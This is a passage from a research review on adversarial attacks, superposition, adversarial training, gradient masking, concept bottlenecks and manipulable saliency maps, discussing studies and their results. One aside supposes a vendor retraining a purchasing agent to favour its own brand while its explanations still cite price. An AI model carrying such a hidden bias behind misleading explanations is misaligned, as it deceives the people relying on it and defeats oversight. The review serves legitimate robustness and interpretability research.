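Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a different attack, which added a little noise and took one step along the gradient. They trained 30 networks on data that ranged from every feature appearing in every input to each appearing in one input in ten. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, apart from a dip when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, which Gorton and Lewis don't explain. Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, but they argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, because fewer active features give an attacker fewer ways to disrupt the network.

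Stevinson and colleagues instead controlled how many dimensions their networks had for representing classes. The networks were trained to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in its favour. With fewer dimensions than classes, gradient attacks succeeded, and their direction closely matched the one predicted from the overlaps between the classes' directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match). With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

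The task partly explains why no attacks succeeded, though. A network with enough room can add up the evidence exactly, so any change to the input that alters its answer also alters the correct answer. More room doesn't guarantee this with photographs. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

They also trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car also shifts the scores for horse and ship, and the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of that pattern follows from the design, because with two dimensions all ten scores are weighted sums of the same two numbers.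 The experiment shows that overlap influences attacks on real images, but not that removing the overlap would prevent them.

The superposition account also has to explain why an attack on one network often fools another. In the toy task, attacks transferred more often when the data led networks to arrange their features similarly. Only 5% transferred when the features appeared independently and different networks arranged them differently, compared with 98% when the features appeared together in a fixed cyclic pattern, which led to almost identical arrangements. This could reconcile superposition with the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that a new network can learn real classes from another network's adversarial perturbations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful computations, but they didn't test this.

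### Objections to the superposition account

Critics of the early toy results questioned how superposition was measured. Elhage and colleagues counted features per dimension by summing the squared weights and dividing by the number of dimensions. In many networks, doubling every weight in a layer would quadruple this count without changing which class gets the highest score. Defenders replied that the toy network can't be rescaled this way, because the same weights compress and restore the features and the output must match the input in magnitude. Elhage and colleagues also measured individual features in a way that doesn't depend on scale, and the results broadly agreed with the count. This answers the objection for the toy networks, but the count remains unsuitable for most real ones.

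A more serious objection was that the evidence was only correlational. A network that learns more features gives an attacker more features to exploit, so vulnerability might rise with their number even if overlap did no harm. The later experiment by Stevinson and colleagues largely resolves this for toy networks, because successful attacks disappeared when the network got more dimensions but kept all its classes. The objection still stands for real networks, where Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition and observe the effect on robustness.

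The critics' main counterexample was a 2022 finding by Huang and colleagues that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same performance and number of parameters. If narrow layers pack features more tightly, superposition should make deep, narrow networks less robust. Defenders doubted that narrow layers pack features more tightly, because two networks that learn the same features with the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition. The critics answered that a narrow layer must hold more information per neuron if it carries the same information as a wide one. The disagreement depends on how many features each layer carries at once, which neither side had measured. Even a clear answer might not settle it, because depth changes much else about a network.

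### What adversarial training does to overlap

If overlap between features (superposition) makes networks vulnerable, training against attacks should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues briefly tried this on their toy networks and found that it did. But removing superposition completely took large perturbations, with a norm 80% of the input's.

Gorton and Lewis examined the effect more thoroughly by training their 100-feature networks on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked inputs, where each attack changed the input by a tenth of its length. At the same sparsity, the robust networks represented fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the one pair they present in detail, average interference between features was about half as large in the robust network. An attack on the ordinary network activated many interfering features at once, while an attack on the robust one activated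 about as few as a normal input did.

The robust networks were often even less vulnerable than their features per dimension would predict. The arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number, so counting features can't fully explain robustness even in a toy network.

In real networks, nobody knows the true features, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. They studied several versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against $\ell_2$ attacks of different sizes. For a given number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and wrote that they had no other hypothesis for the cause.

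Another possible explanation is that adversarial training concentrates the activations in fewer directions, which would leave the autoencoder less to reconstruct. Its error could then fall even if the features overlapped as much as before, or more. Stevinson and colleagues found that simpler activations came with more interference in a vision transformer when they increased weight decay. The number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, while the correlation between overlap and the side effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The ResNet-18 result shows that robust networks have activations that are easier to compress, but less superposition is only one possible reason.

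Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activated more autoencoder features than ordinary images did. In the last stage of the network, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference would produce an increase, but so might an autoencoder that responds badly to unusual inputs.

### Networks that gain features

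Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition differently and found that adversarial training can increase it. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, but looked at how the layer divides its activity among the features rather than at the reconstruction error. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total activity over many inputs, then

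$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the shares, $F$ the number of "effective features" and $N$ the number of neurons. In a layer of two neurons, four equally active features give $F = 4$ and $\psi = 2$. If one feature has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6 and $\psi$ about 1.3. Bereska and colleagues count any $\psi$ above 1 as superposition. In toy networks, where they could check the true amount of superposition, the measure correlated with it at 0.94.

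They then trained networks of several types and sizes against attacks of increasing strength. On two-class tasks, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice its level after ordinary training, but on ten-class tasks it fell by up to 60%, most of all in early layers. With three classes, mild adversarial training often raised the number and stronger training lowered it again. The effect also depended on width, as networks with one hidden layer of eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even on ten-class tasks.

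Bereska and colleagues explain this by spare capacity, which lets a network add features that help it resist attack. A network without spare capacity has to drop some features instead. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers rose up to fourfold. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the deep layers no longer gained features.

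$F$ can rise without the network learning anything new. In the four-feature example, $F$ rises from 2.6 to 4 if the network uses the same features more evenly. The features' directions can stay the same, and so can the overlap between any two of them. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks, not to count features literally, and the results depend on how well the autoencoder works.

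Even so, the findings conflict with the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, though much less with what Gorton and Lewis measured. Their toy network had five features for every dimension, and ResNet-18 has to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes using a final layer of 512 numbers. Bereska and colleagues would also expect a reduction under such crowded conditions. The results for deep layers are harder to reconcile, because crowding alone doesn't explain a fourfold gain in features on CIFAR-10's ten classes when so many smaller networks lost features with ten classes. But reconstruction error and effective features can also diverge within one layer, since a network may use its features more evenly while its activations become easier to compress. Applying both measures to the same networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

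Having fewer features can't fully explain why robust networks often look more interpretable if adversarial training gives some networks more features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the added features may be closer to concepts that people recognise, or that only crowded networks become more interpretable. They didn't measure interpretability, so their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

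### Features that robust networks give up

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that the reductions occur because adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, the useful patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. On this account, the network needs less superposition because it has fewer features to represent. The paper is a single-author preprint and uses the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis.

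Elimadi first confirmed that adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones, then built data with features of known type. Thirty were labelled robust and could take values up to 6.0, while the other 70 were labelled non-robust and could reach only 0.2. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity. An ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels, where each feature was absent from 88% or 90% of inputs.

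This result is largely due to the chosen values. At 88% sparsity, an input contains between three and four strong features on average, each with a value between 5 and 6, so its length is about 10. The attack is a tenth of that, or about 1, which is five times the largest value a weak feature can take. Because the loss squares the errors, an error in a strong feature can also add up to 900 times as much to the loss as an error in a weak one. No feature has an intermediate strength, so any sensible cut-off would remove exactly seventy features.

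The comparison with ordinary training shows that the attacks cause the loss of the weak features, since an ordinary network had room for them. But "non-robust" means little more than "weak" in this experiment, because the task is to restore the input and there are no labels that a perturbation could turn a feature against. Elimadi acknowledges that the data only approximate the original idea, and also chose the range of sparsity because the effect appeared consistently there. A stricter test would use features of many strengths, or features that are equally strong but not equally easy to reverse.

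If the explanation holds in real networks, adversarial training makes them clearer partly by making them represent less. Suppose slightly odd wording in a supplier's emails tends to precede late deliveries. An ordinary purchasing agent might pick up this faint signal, while an adversarially trained one might discard it because a seller could easily fake it. The developer would then have one less feature to trace, but the clinic using the agent would lose a warning about late deliveries.

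### Tracing one behaviour through a language model

None of these measures shows whether a person could follow a computation from input to output. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), also a single-author preprint, comes closer by measuring the size of circuits. Elimadi started with copies of the published GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and trained one in the ordinary way and several others adversarially. All the copies trained on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order.

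The attacks changed the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, not the text. An attack raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64 and the most robust copy's by only 0.36. This robustness to small numerical changes may not protect against a seller who rewords a product description.

The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Both copies chose the right name in more than 99% of cases. At the positions that matter for this task, 1,612 autoencoder features were active in the ordinary copy and 1,196 in the robust one, or 26% fewer. Three pairs of separately trained autoencoders all showed fewer active features in the robust copy. The autoencoders' reconstruction error was also 2.65% lower for the robust copy.

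Measured without an autoencoder, the robust copy's activations varied more strongly along a few leading directions. This supports Elimadi's claim that the robust copy's activations are simpler. It also makes the alternative explanation of Gorton and Lewis's result more plausible, because this concentration could lower an autoencoder's error without reducing overlap.

To find circuits, Elimadi treated the model as 156 components joined by 32,491 connections and estimated how much each connection contributes to the choice of name. Elimadi then kept the normal values of the strongest connections and replaced the rest with values from a sentence with the two names swapped. Faithfulness here is the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains after this replacement. The table gives the smallest number of connections, among the sizes Elimadi tried, that reached each level of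 faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

So the model with fewer active features doesn't always have the smaller circuit. This is possible because the feature count covers one layer, while the circuit covers connections throughout the model. Elimadi treats any circuit below 85% faithfulness as a fragment. By that standard, the robust copy is never harder to trace, and it is much easier to trace when the account must be nearly complete. A developer checking an agent for hidden behaviour would need that level of completeness, since a circuit with 85% faithfulness could leave out something important.

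The gap at 90% is less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary copy reached 89% with 2,000 connections, and missing the threshold by one percentage point doubled the size of its circuit. The gap at 95% is more convincing, since the ordinary copy reached only 91% with 8,000 connections. But the robust copy's results were uneven, rising to 97% with 2,000 connections and falling to 92% with 4,000. Elimadi searched for circuits only once per model, using 200 sentences, so we don't know how much these numbers would vary with another sample.

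Other models give some support to the result at high thresholds. Three additional robust copies that passed the same checks also reached 95% with 2,000 connections, although Elimadi compared them all with the same ordinary copy. In a new pair trained on a different collection of text, the ordinary model needed 8,000 connections and the robust one needed 2,000. The robust model in that pair also needed fewer connections at 70%, 512 compared with 1,000, which reverses the order in the first pair. The ordinary copy's advantage at low faithfulness in the first pair may therefore have been due to chance.

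Even the smaller circuits have two thousand connections, about 6% of the total, which is far more than a person can readily follow. In the ordinary copy, the circuits have sixteen thousand, about half of the model's connections, so the search barely narrowed down where the behaviour comes from.

The robust copy may also have smaller circuits because it performs the task less strongly. In a second task, the model reads that an event began in a year such as 1732 and has to complete a later year in the same century. The score is the probability the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the rest. It was 0.67 for the ordinary copy and 0.44 for the robust one, and across versions it fell as robustness rose. The robust copy again used fewer features (360 against 563) and reached 95% faithfulness with fewer connections (2,000 against 8,000). Elimadi doesn't count this as independent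 support, because a weaker behaviour could need a smaller circuit. Accuracy might not reveal a similar decline on the task with names, because it records only which name scores higher. A model can stay above 99% while its preference for the right name weakens.

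## Does building a model to be interpretable make it more robust?

Some developers build a model to be interpretable in the hope that this will also make it more robust. They may train the model to have sensible explanations, make it decide from concepts that people can name, or use explanations to find and repair weaknesses. But these methods often make the model smoother too, meaning that its output changes more slowly as its input changes. Smoothness alone gives some protection against small perturbations, so a gain in robustness doesn't show that interpretability caused it.

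### Penalizing large gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived an idea from 1992 and trained networks to have small gradients:

$$\min_\theta\; H(y,\hat y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\|_2^2.$$

$H$ is the usual loss for the prediction $\hat y$ when the correct label is $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the gradient is small, an attacker gains little by making small changes to a training image. Ross and Doshi-Velez expected the same penalty to make saliency maps less noisy.

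Ross and Doshi-Velez tested small networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters, using one-step attacks. The penalized networks were the most resistant to large perturbations made for other networks, but they were still vulnerable to perturbations made from their own gradients. The researchers had also chosen $\lambda$ based on how well the networks resisted attacks made for other networks.

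In a pilot study, eleven people saw images that an attack had altered until a network gave a chosen wrong digit. People also picked that digit as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the handwritten images that fooled the penalized network, compared with 2.0% of those that fooled an ordinary network. On house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Attacks that fooled the penalized network therefore more often changed what people saw. The study was small and didn't include adversarially trained networks.

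### Gradient masking

A defence can also seem to work because of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because an attacker can no longer use its gradients to decide how to change the input.

One example from Ross and Doshi-Velez's comparison is defensive distillation. A developer trains one network with its class scores divided by a "temperature" such as 50, trains a second with the same division on the first one's softened probabilities, then removes the division before use. The second network has learned to produce very large scores to make up for the division. If the correct class now leads by 250, the probability left for the other classes is about $e^{-250}$, or $10^{-109}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability, so it also becomes zero, and an attack that follows the gradient doesn't change the image.

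Ross and Doshi-Velez found this on handwritten digits and printed letters, where the "attacked" images were usually identical to the originals. Perturbations made for other networks fooled the distilled network at least as easily as an undefended one. An attack designed to raise the probability of a specific wrong class also worked, because the gradient of that loss doesn't vanish when the probability is tiny.

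These failures suggest some checks. It is a warning sign if perturbations made using another model reduce accuracy more than those made from the model's own gradients, if a larger perturbation doesn't reduce accuracy further, or if the model withstands a one-step attack but fails against one that takes many small steps. The model can also be tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one that uses no gradients, and with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence.

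The gradient penalty passes the first check, since the penalized networks' own gradients produced the more damaging attacks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested the penalty in a harder setting, on a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, with ImageNet photographs. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy fell from 84.19% to zero under AutoAttack. The penalized model remained robust even to large perturbations, and it was slightly more accurate on unaltered photographs than a leading adversarially trained model. Its training included no attacked images and took 60% as much compute as a low-compute form of adversarial training. The penalty did not specify which parts of a photograph should matter, so smoothness alone can account for a lot of robustness.

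### Does the content of the explanation matter?

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the two explanations. They trained networks to match a target saliency map $I(x)$ for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y) - \lambda_d \cos(J_c(x), I(x)) + \lambda_m \|J_c(x)\|\big].$$

$J_c(x)$ is the gradient of the correct class's score. The cosine term pushes the gradient to point the same way as the target map, and the last term keeps the gradient small. Noack and colleagues made the target maps with an adversarially trained network. For each image, they averaged the maps of fifty noisy copies, then set all but the most extreme values to zero. They didn't propose the method as a practical defence, since it requires a network that is already robust.

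As a control, they shuffled the pixels of each target map, which kept the same values but removed any recognisable shape. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under forty-step attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | $\ell_2$ attack, 80/255 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 4/255 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Penalty on the gradients of all class scores | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
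| Shuffled maps | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

Shuffled maps account for about 90% of the gain over ordinary training against the $\ell_2$ attack, but only about 60% of it against the weaker $\ell_\infty$ attack and 13% against the stronger one. So smoothness provides most of the protection against mild attacks, and the content of the map matters more as attacks get stronger. When Noack and colleagues shuffled more of the pixels in tests on handwritten digits, the networks' gradients got smaller but the networks became less robust, which is further evidence that robustness doesn't depend on smoothness alone.

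It's less clear that the maps helped because they were interpretable. Maps from an ordinary network did no better than shuffled ones, even though some of the unshuffled maps picked out a bird's head or the rear of an aeroplane. The robust network's maps may have helped because they carried information about which features that network uses. Noack and colleagues argue that the benefit came from more than copying the robust network, since the averaged maps usually worked better than its raw gradients (46.64% compared with 39.93% at 4/255). But averaging could also help by removing noise from the targets, whether or not it made them clearer to a person. Adversarial training also beat every version on CIFAR-10, and had higher accuracy on unaltered images.

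### Adding explanations to adversarial training

The more recent *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of training. It uses Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that most raise a class's score. The training penalizes the network if an attack changes its heat map, or if the heat map differs from a guide map of the regions the network should use. Drawing guide maps by hand is expensive, so the paper uses a greyscale copy of each photograph instead.

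The classifiers were ResNet-50 models trained on four general photo collections and four sets of wildlife-camera images. The table shows results for four of these eight datasets under a ten-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.02.

| Image set | Unaltered: ordinary training | Unaltered: full method | Attacked: ordinary training | Attacked: full method | Attacked: no guide maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
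| Caltech101 | 98.68% | 99.66% | 38.51% | 98.23% | 97.34% |
| LabelMe | 76.17% | 78.74% | 4.24% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| Camera site 46 | 79.06% | 78.74% | 3.61% | 42.40% | 42.82% |
| Camera site 100 | 92.34% | 91.24% | 12.13% | 55.27% | 62.40% |

The full method produces far more robust models than ordinary training does, with almost no loss of accuracy. The guide maps don't seem to be the reason, since accuracy under attack, averaged over all eight sets, was 56.5% with them and 58.1% without. When Chen and colleagues kept the guide maps but removed the adversarial training, accuracy under attack on LabelMe was only 11.32%. The version without guide maps still penalized changes in the heat map, so stable explanations may have helped. Testing this would require a version with adversarial training and no explanation terms, but the seven rival methods in the comparison don't include the standard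 adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

The guide maps didn't reliably improve the explanations either. One of the paper's measures is how far the network's confidence drops when the highlighted regions are removed, and a larger drop is better. Guide maps increased the drop on four of the eight sets and reduced it on the other four. A greyscale copy shows where a photograph is bright, and brightness is a poor way to tell a fox from a bobcat.

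Chen and colleagues also tried three other attacks and perturbations of up to 0.04. Accuracy fell steadily as the perturbations grew, which is evidence against the crudest kind of gradient masking. They didn't use AutoAttack or an attack designed against the heat-map terms.

Better guide maps did help with distribution shift. When Chen and colleagues tested classifiers on photo collections not used in training, replacing the greyscale copies used as guides with human-drawn maps raised accuracy from 39.04% to 45.44% on one collection and from 46.59% to 56.80% on another. A plain gradient penalty reached 43.04% and 52.96%, better than the greyscale guides but worse than the human-drawn ones. This is some evidence that training a network to focus on particular parts of an image can make it more robust to changed conditions, if those parts are well chosen. The experiment didn't test whether human-drawn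 guides also help against attacks.

### Deciding from named concepts

Instead of correcting explanations during training, a developer can build them into the model. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people have named, then decides from those estimates alone. Suppose a bird classifier estimates from a photograph that "curved beak" is 0.9 and "long legs" is 0.2, where 1 means certainly present. A simple second stage might then compute

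$$\text{hawk} = 3 \times 0.9 - 0.2 = 2.5, \qquad \text{crane} = 3 \times 0.2 - 0.9 = -0.3.$$

The model outputs "hawk", and anyone can see that the beak was the main reason. If the beak is in fact straight, a person can correct the model's estimate of its shape and get a new prediction.

This might make the model harder to fool, since an attacker has to change its estimates for the beak or the legs rather than an arbitrary hidden value. But the bottleneck makes only the last step, from concepts to label, readable. An ordinary neural network still estimates the concepts from the pixels, and it can use non-robust features to detect a curved beak just as it could to detect a hawk.

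In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) tested the idea on networks that predict ratings of film soundtrack excerpts for eight qualities, such as sadness and tension. The interpretable network first estimated seven musical concepts, including dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and computed the ratings from these. One black-box network had no such bottleneck. Another had the same architecture as the interpretable network, but its seven middle values were not trained to represent concepts.

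On unaltered music, the interpretable network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with 0.73 for the plain black box and 0.70 for the black box with the interpretable network's architecture. The adversarially trained versions of those two black boxes scored 0.67 and 0.66. The average error was 0.10 or 0.11 for all five networks. The attack changed each input value by at most 0.001, in up to 1,000 steps. It increased the errors of both black boxes without adversarial training much more than the interpretable network's ($t = 13.04$ and $12.10$). The interpretable network was about as robust as the adversarially trained ones.

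The control rules out architecture as the cause, but not extra data. The interpretable network was also trained on 5,000 excerpts with concept ratings, whereas the black boxes were trained only on the 360 soundtrack excerpts. Training on more varied music could have made it more robust even if the extra ratings had been for something meaningless. The $t$ values also overstate the certainty, because they treat 360 predictions from only ten training runs as separate observations.

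The attack was fairly crude as well. Each step was 0.002, twice the allowed change, so every value either jumped from one limit to the other or stayed where it was. A thousand such steps can miss more damaging perturbations between the limits. Hoedt and colleagues did not report any transferred or gradient-free attacks, so gradient masking remains possible.

### Attacking the concepts

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, comes to a much less favourable view of concept bottlenecks. He calculated how far the concept estimates have to move before the answer changes. If the second stage is a weighted sum, the shortest move from the correct class $y$ to a wrong class $t$ has length

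$$\rho = \frac{\text{score}_y - \text{score}_t}{\|w_y - w_t\|_2},$$

where $w_y$ and $w_t$ are the two classes' weights. In the bird example, the scores differ by 2.8 and the weights by $(4, -4)$, which has length 5.66, so $\rho$ is about 0.5. Moving both estimates to 0.55 produces a tie between hawk and crane.

Sridhar trained a model with 312 concepts on fifteen bird species. It was 72.2% accurate, and the average move needed to change its answer was 0.46. A move of that size, spread evenly over all the concepts, changes each by less than 0.03. He then added a training term that rewards a larger $\rho$.

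| Strength of the term | Accuracy | Average move needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

The paper's summary reports that $\rho$ increases to over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of about two points, but those two results come from different settings. The larger values are also hard to interpret as robustness. Each concept estimate lies between 0 and 1, so the vector of 312 estimates can't move by more than $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7. A model can achieve a much larger $\rho$ by nearly ignoring its concepts. Dividing the weights in the bird example by 100 and giving "hawk" a fixed bonus of 1 raises $\rho$ to about 18, but the model then classifies every bird as a hawk. The drop in accuracy suggests that something similar may have happened in the paper's models.

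The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they let the attacker change different things. Hoedt and colleagues' attacker could change only the sound, so it could affect the concepts only through the network that estimates them. Sridhar's calculation starts from the concepts, as though the attacker could change them directly. He proves that changing the concepts by $\rho$ requires changing the pixels by at least $\rho/L$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the estimates can respond to the pixels. In ordinary networks $L$ can be very large, which makes this guarantee very weak, and Sridhar doesn't measure $L$. He shows attacks on actual photographs for only two birds.

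The models also differ in their number of concepts, and seven concepts give an attacker fewer small changes to combine than 312 do. Hoedt and colleagues measured how far the predicted ratings moved, while Sridhar measured the distance to a different answer, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Finally, Sridhar had no black-box model for comparison. The same formula works on the last layer of almost any classifier, so his results don't show that naming the concepts made the model easier to attack.

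The clinic's purchasing agent would usually face the kind of attacker that Hoedt and colleagues studied. A seller can't directly set the agent's "delivers on time" estimate to 0.9, but can write a product description that leads the agent to estimate 0.9. A bottleneck would let the manager notice and correct the wrong estimate, but only if she checks it.

### Finding and repairing weaknesses

Interpretability can also help someone who isn't trying to make the whole model readable. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, includes adversarial examples among those methods. In 2021, Casper and colleagues used an image generator to create attacks that looked like recognisable features instead of noise. A person could look at the successful attacks, guess which association had fooled the classifier, and test the guess by pasting one natural photograph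 into another. The test is essential because, as the survey points out, interpretability methods produce hypotheses rather than conclusions.

The purchasing agent's developer could do the same with "ergonomic" by adding the word to fifty ordinary listings and checking whether the agent pays more. That would confirm the weakness, but a fix also has to work for wordings the developer never tried, such as "posture-friendly".

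*Explainability-Guided Defense* is one of the few papers to test a repair on new kinds of input, though LIME, which guides the repair, uses only the network's inputs and outputs, not its internals. The method flags a pixel if LIME gives it a large weight that a reference network doesn't support, if the output is very sensitive to it, or if its LIME weight varies a lot between similar images. Training then masks the flagged pixels, penalizes the gradient there and adds one-step adversarial examples. The reference network is an ordinary ResNet-50, which may itself rely on non-robust features.

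On CIFAR-10, the repair raised accuracy under a multi-step attack from 44.06% to 71.41% when each pixel could change by 0.01. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy rose from 23.06% to 41.96%. Accuracy on unaltered images reportedly hardly suffered, but the paper's text gives no figures for this. To test the repair on new conditions, the researchers attacked images that already had noise, blur or simulated weather. Average accuracy under the same attack rose from 50.47% to 84.81%.

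So the repair appears to carry over, but the last figure is strange because both the repaired and unrepaired models did better on corrupted images than on clean ones under the same attack. Corruption normally makes classification harder, so the two tests may have used different models or settings.

The results for fog look like gradient masking. As the allowed change grew from 0.01 to 0.03, the repaired model's accuracy stayed at about 57% under the one-step attack but fell from 34.31% to 2.01% under the multi-step attack. Training on one-step attacks can cause this, because a network may learn to make that step harmless without resisting other changes. For most other corruptions the gap was much smaller, and accuracy under the multi-step attack was still 60.44% on average at 0.03. The paper reports no results from AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, which could show how much of this robustness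 is real.

Its theoretical argument also has a gap. The minimum size it gives for a successful attack assumes that the gradients at flagged pixels are zero, when training has only made them small. Small gradients across thousands of pixels can add up to a large shift, as Goodfellow and colleagues found.

The experiments also don't show that LIME contributed anything, since the repaired model had adversarial training and a gradient penalty as well. A simple control, based on Noack and colleagues' shuffled maps, would be to flag the same number of pixels at random and leave the rest of the training unchanged. If the resulting model were equally robust, the explanations would not have contributed to the repair.

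## Can explanations be trusted when someone tries to mislead them?

Anyone who uses explanations to find and repair a model's weaknesses needs those explanations to be reliable. Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent rejects a delivery photo because of a cracked chair leg, and its saliency map highlights the crack. If a change to the photo too small to see would make the map highlight the wall behind the chair instead, the first map is weak evidence about how the agent judges chairs. Tocchetti and colleagues treat the robustness of explanation methods as a separate research topic from the use of explanations to make models robust.

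An explanation can fail in three ways. It can change while the prediction stays the same, as with the chair. It can stay the same while the behaviour changes, for example if a vendor retrains the agent to favour its own brand and its explanations still give price as the reason. Or it may have been unfaithful from the start, without any attack. Testing whether an explanation is stable detects only the first failure, so a map that always highlights the centre of the photo would pass even though it explains nothing.

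### Why a gradient can swing while the output barely moves

A saliency map shows slopes, and a function's slope can change much faster than its value. Take a model with a single input:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x).$$

At $x = 0$ the slope is 11, so raising the input seems to raise the score steeply. At $x = 0.00314$ the slope is $-9$, which suggests the opposite, although the output has risen by only 0.003. The slope reverses this quickly because the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, reaches 10,000 in this example.

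With many inputs, a small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. For a linear classifier $H$ is zero, so the saliency map is the same for every image. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) analyzes the next simplest model, $g(w^\top x)$ with a curved function $g$. Changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign alters the gradient by a proportion that grows with $\|w\|_1$, and so with the number of pixels. Small changes add up here just as they do in attacks on predictions. But this model doesn't fully explain fragile maps, because every pixel's importance changes by the same factor, which leaves the map looking the same. Changing which pixels stand out requires at least two neurons with different weights.

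Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) described the problem geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. The images that get the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface doesn't change the score, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends, so an attacker can change the gradient while keeping the score the same. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound doesn't limit how much the gradient can turn.

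### How far attackers can change a map

Ghorbani and colleagues tested three kinds of saliency map on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They first raised or lowered every pixel value at random by 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The maps looked more stable than this figure suggests, because their overall shape hardly changed. Perturbations designed to disrupt the maps altered them much more, without changing any predicted class. One moved the highlighted area from a lorry to a cloud above it.

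They also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most. After the attack, an average of only two of the five most influential images remained in the top five.

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can even choose the new map. To give an image $x$ a target map $h^t$, they searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

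$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $g$ the network's output and $\gamma$ the weight on keeping the output the same. They tried this with six explanation methods and 100 images for each. The altered images had maps that closely resembled the targets, such as a photograph of a dog with the map of a cat. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

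Robust predictions therefore don't guarantee robust explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues found that in deep networks, the image change that most disturbs a map can be at right angles to the one that most disturbs the prediction. They also noted that the altered map is still correct, since it shows the network's gradient at the altered image. So a faithful map can also be fragile, and a fragile map reveals little about how the network treats similar photographs.

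### What smoothing does, and what it costs

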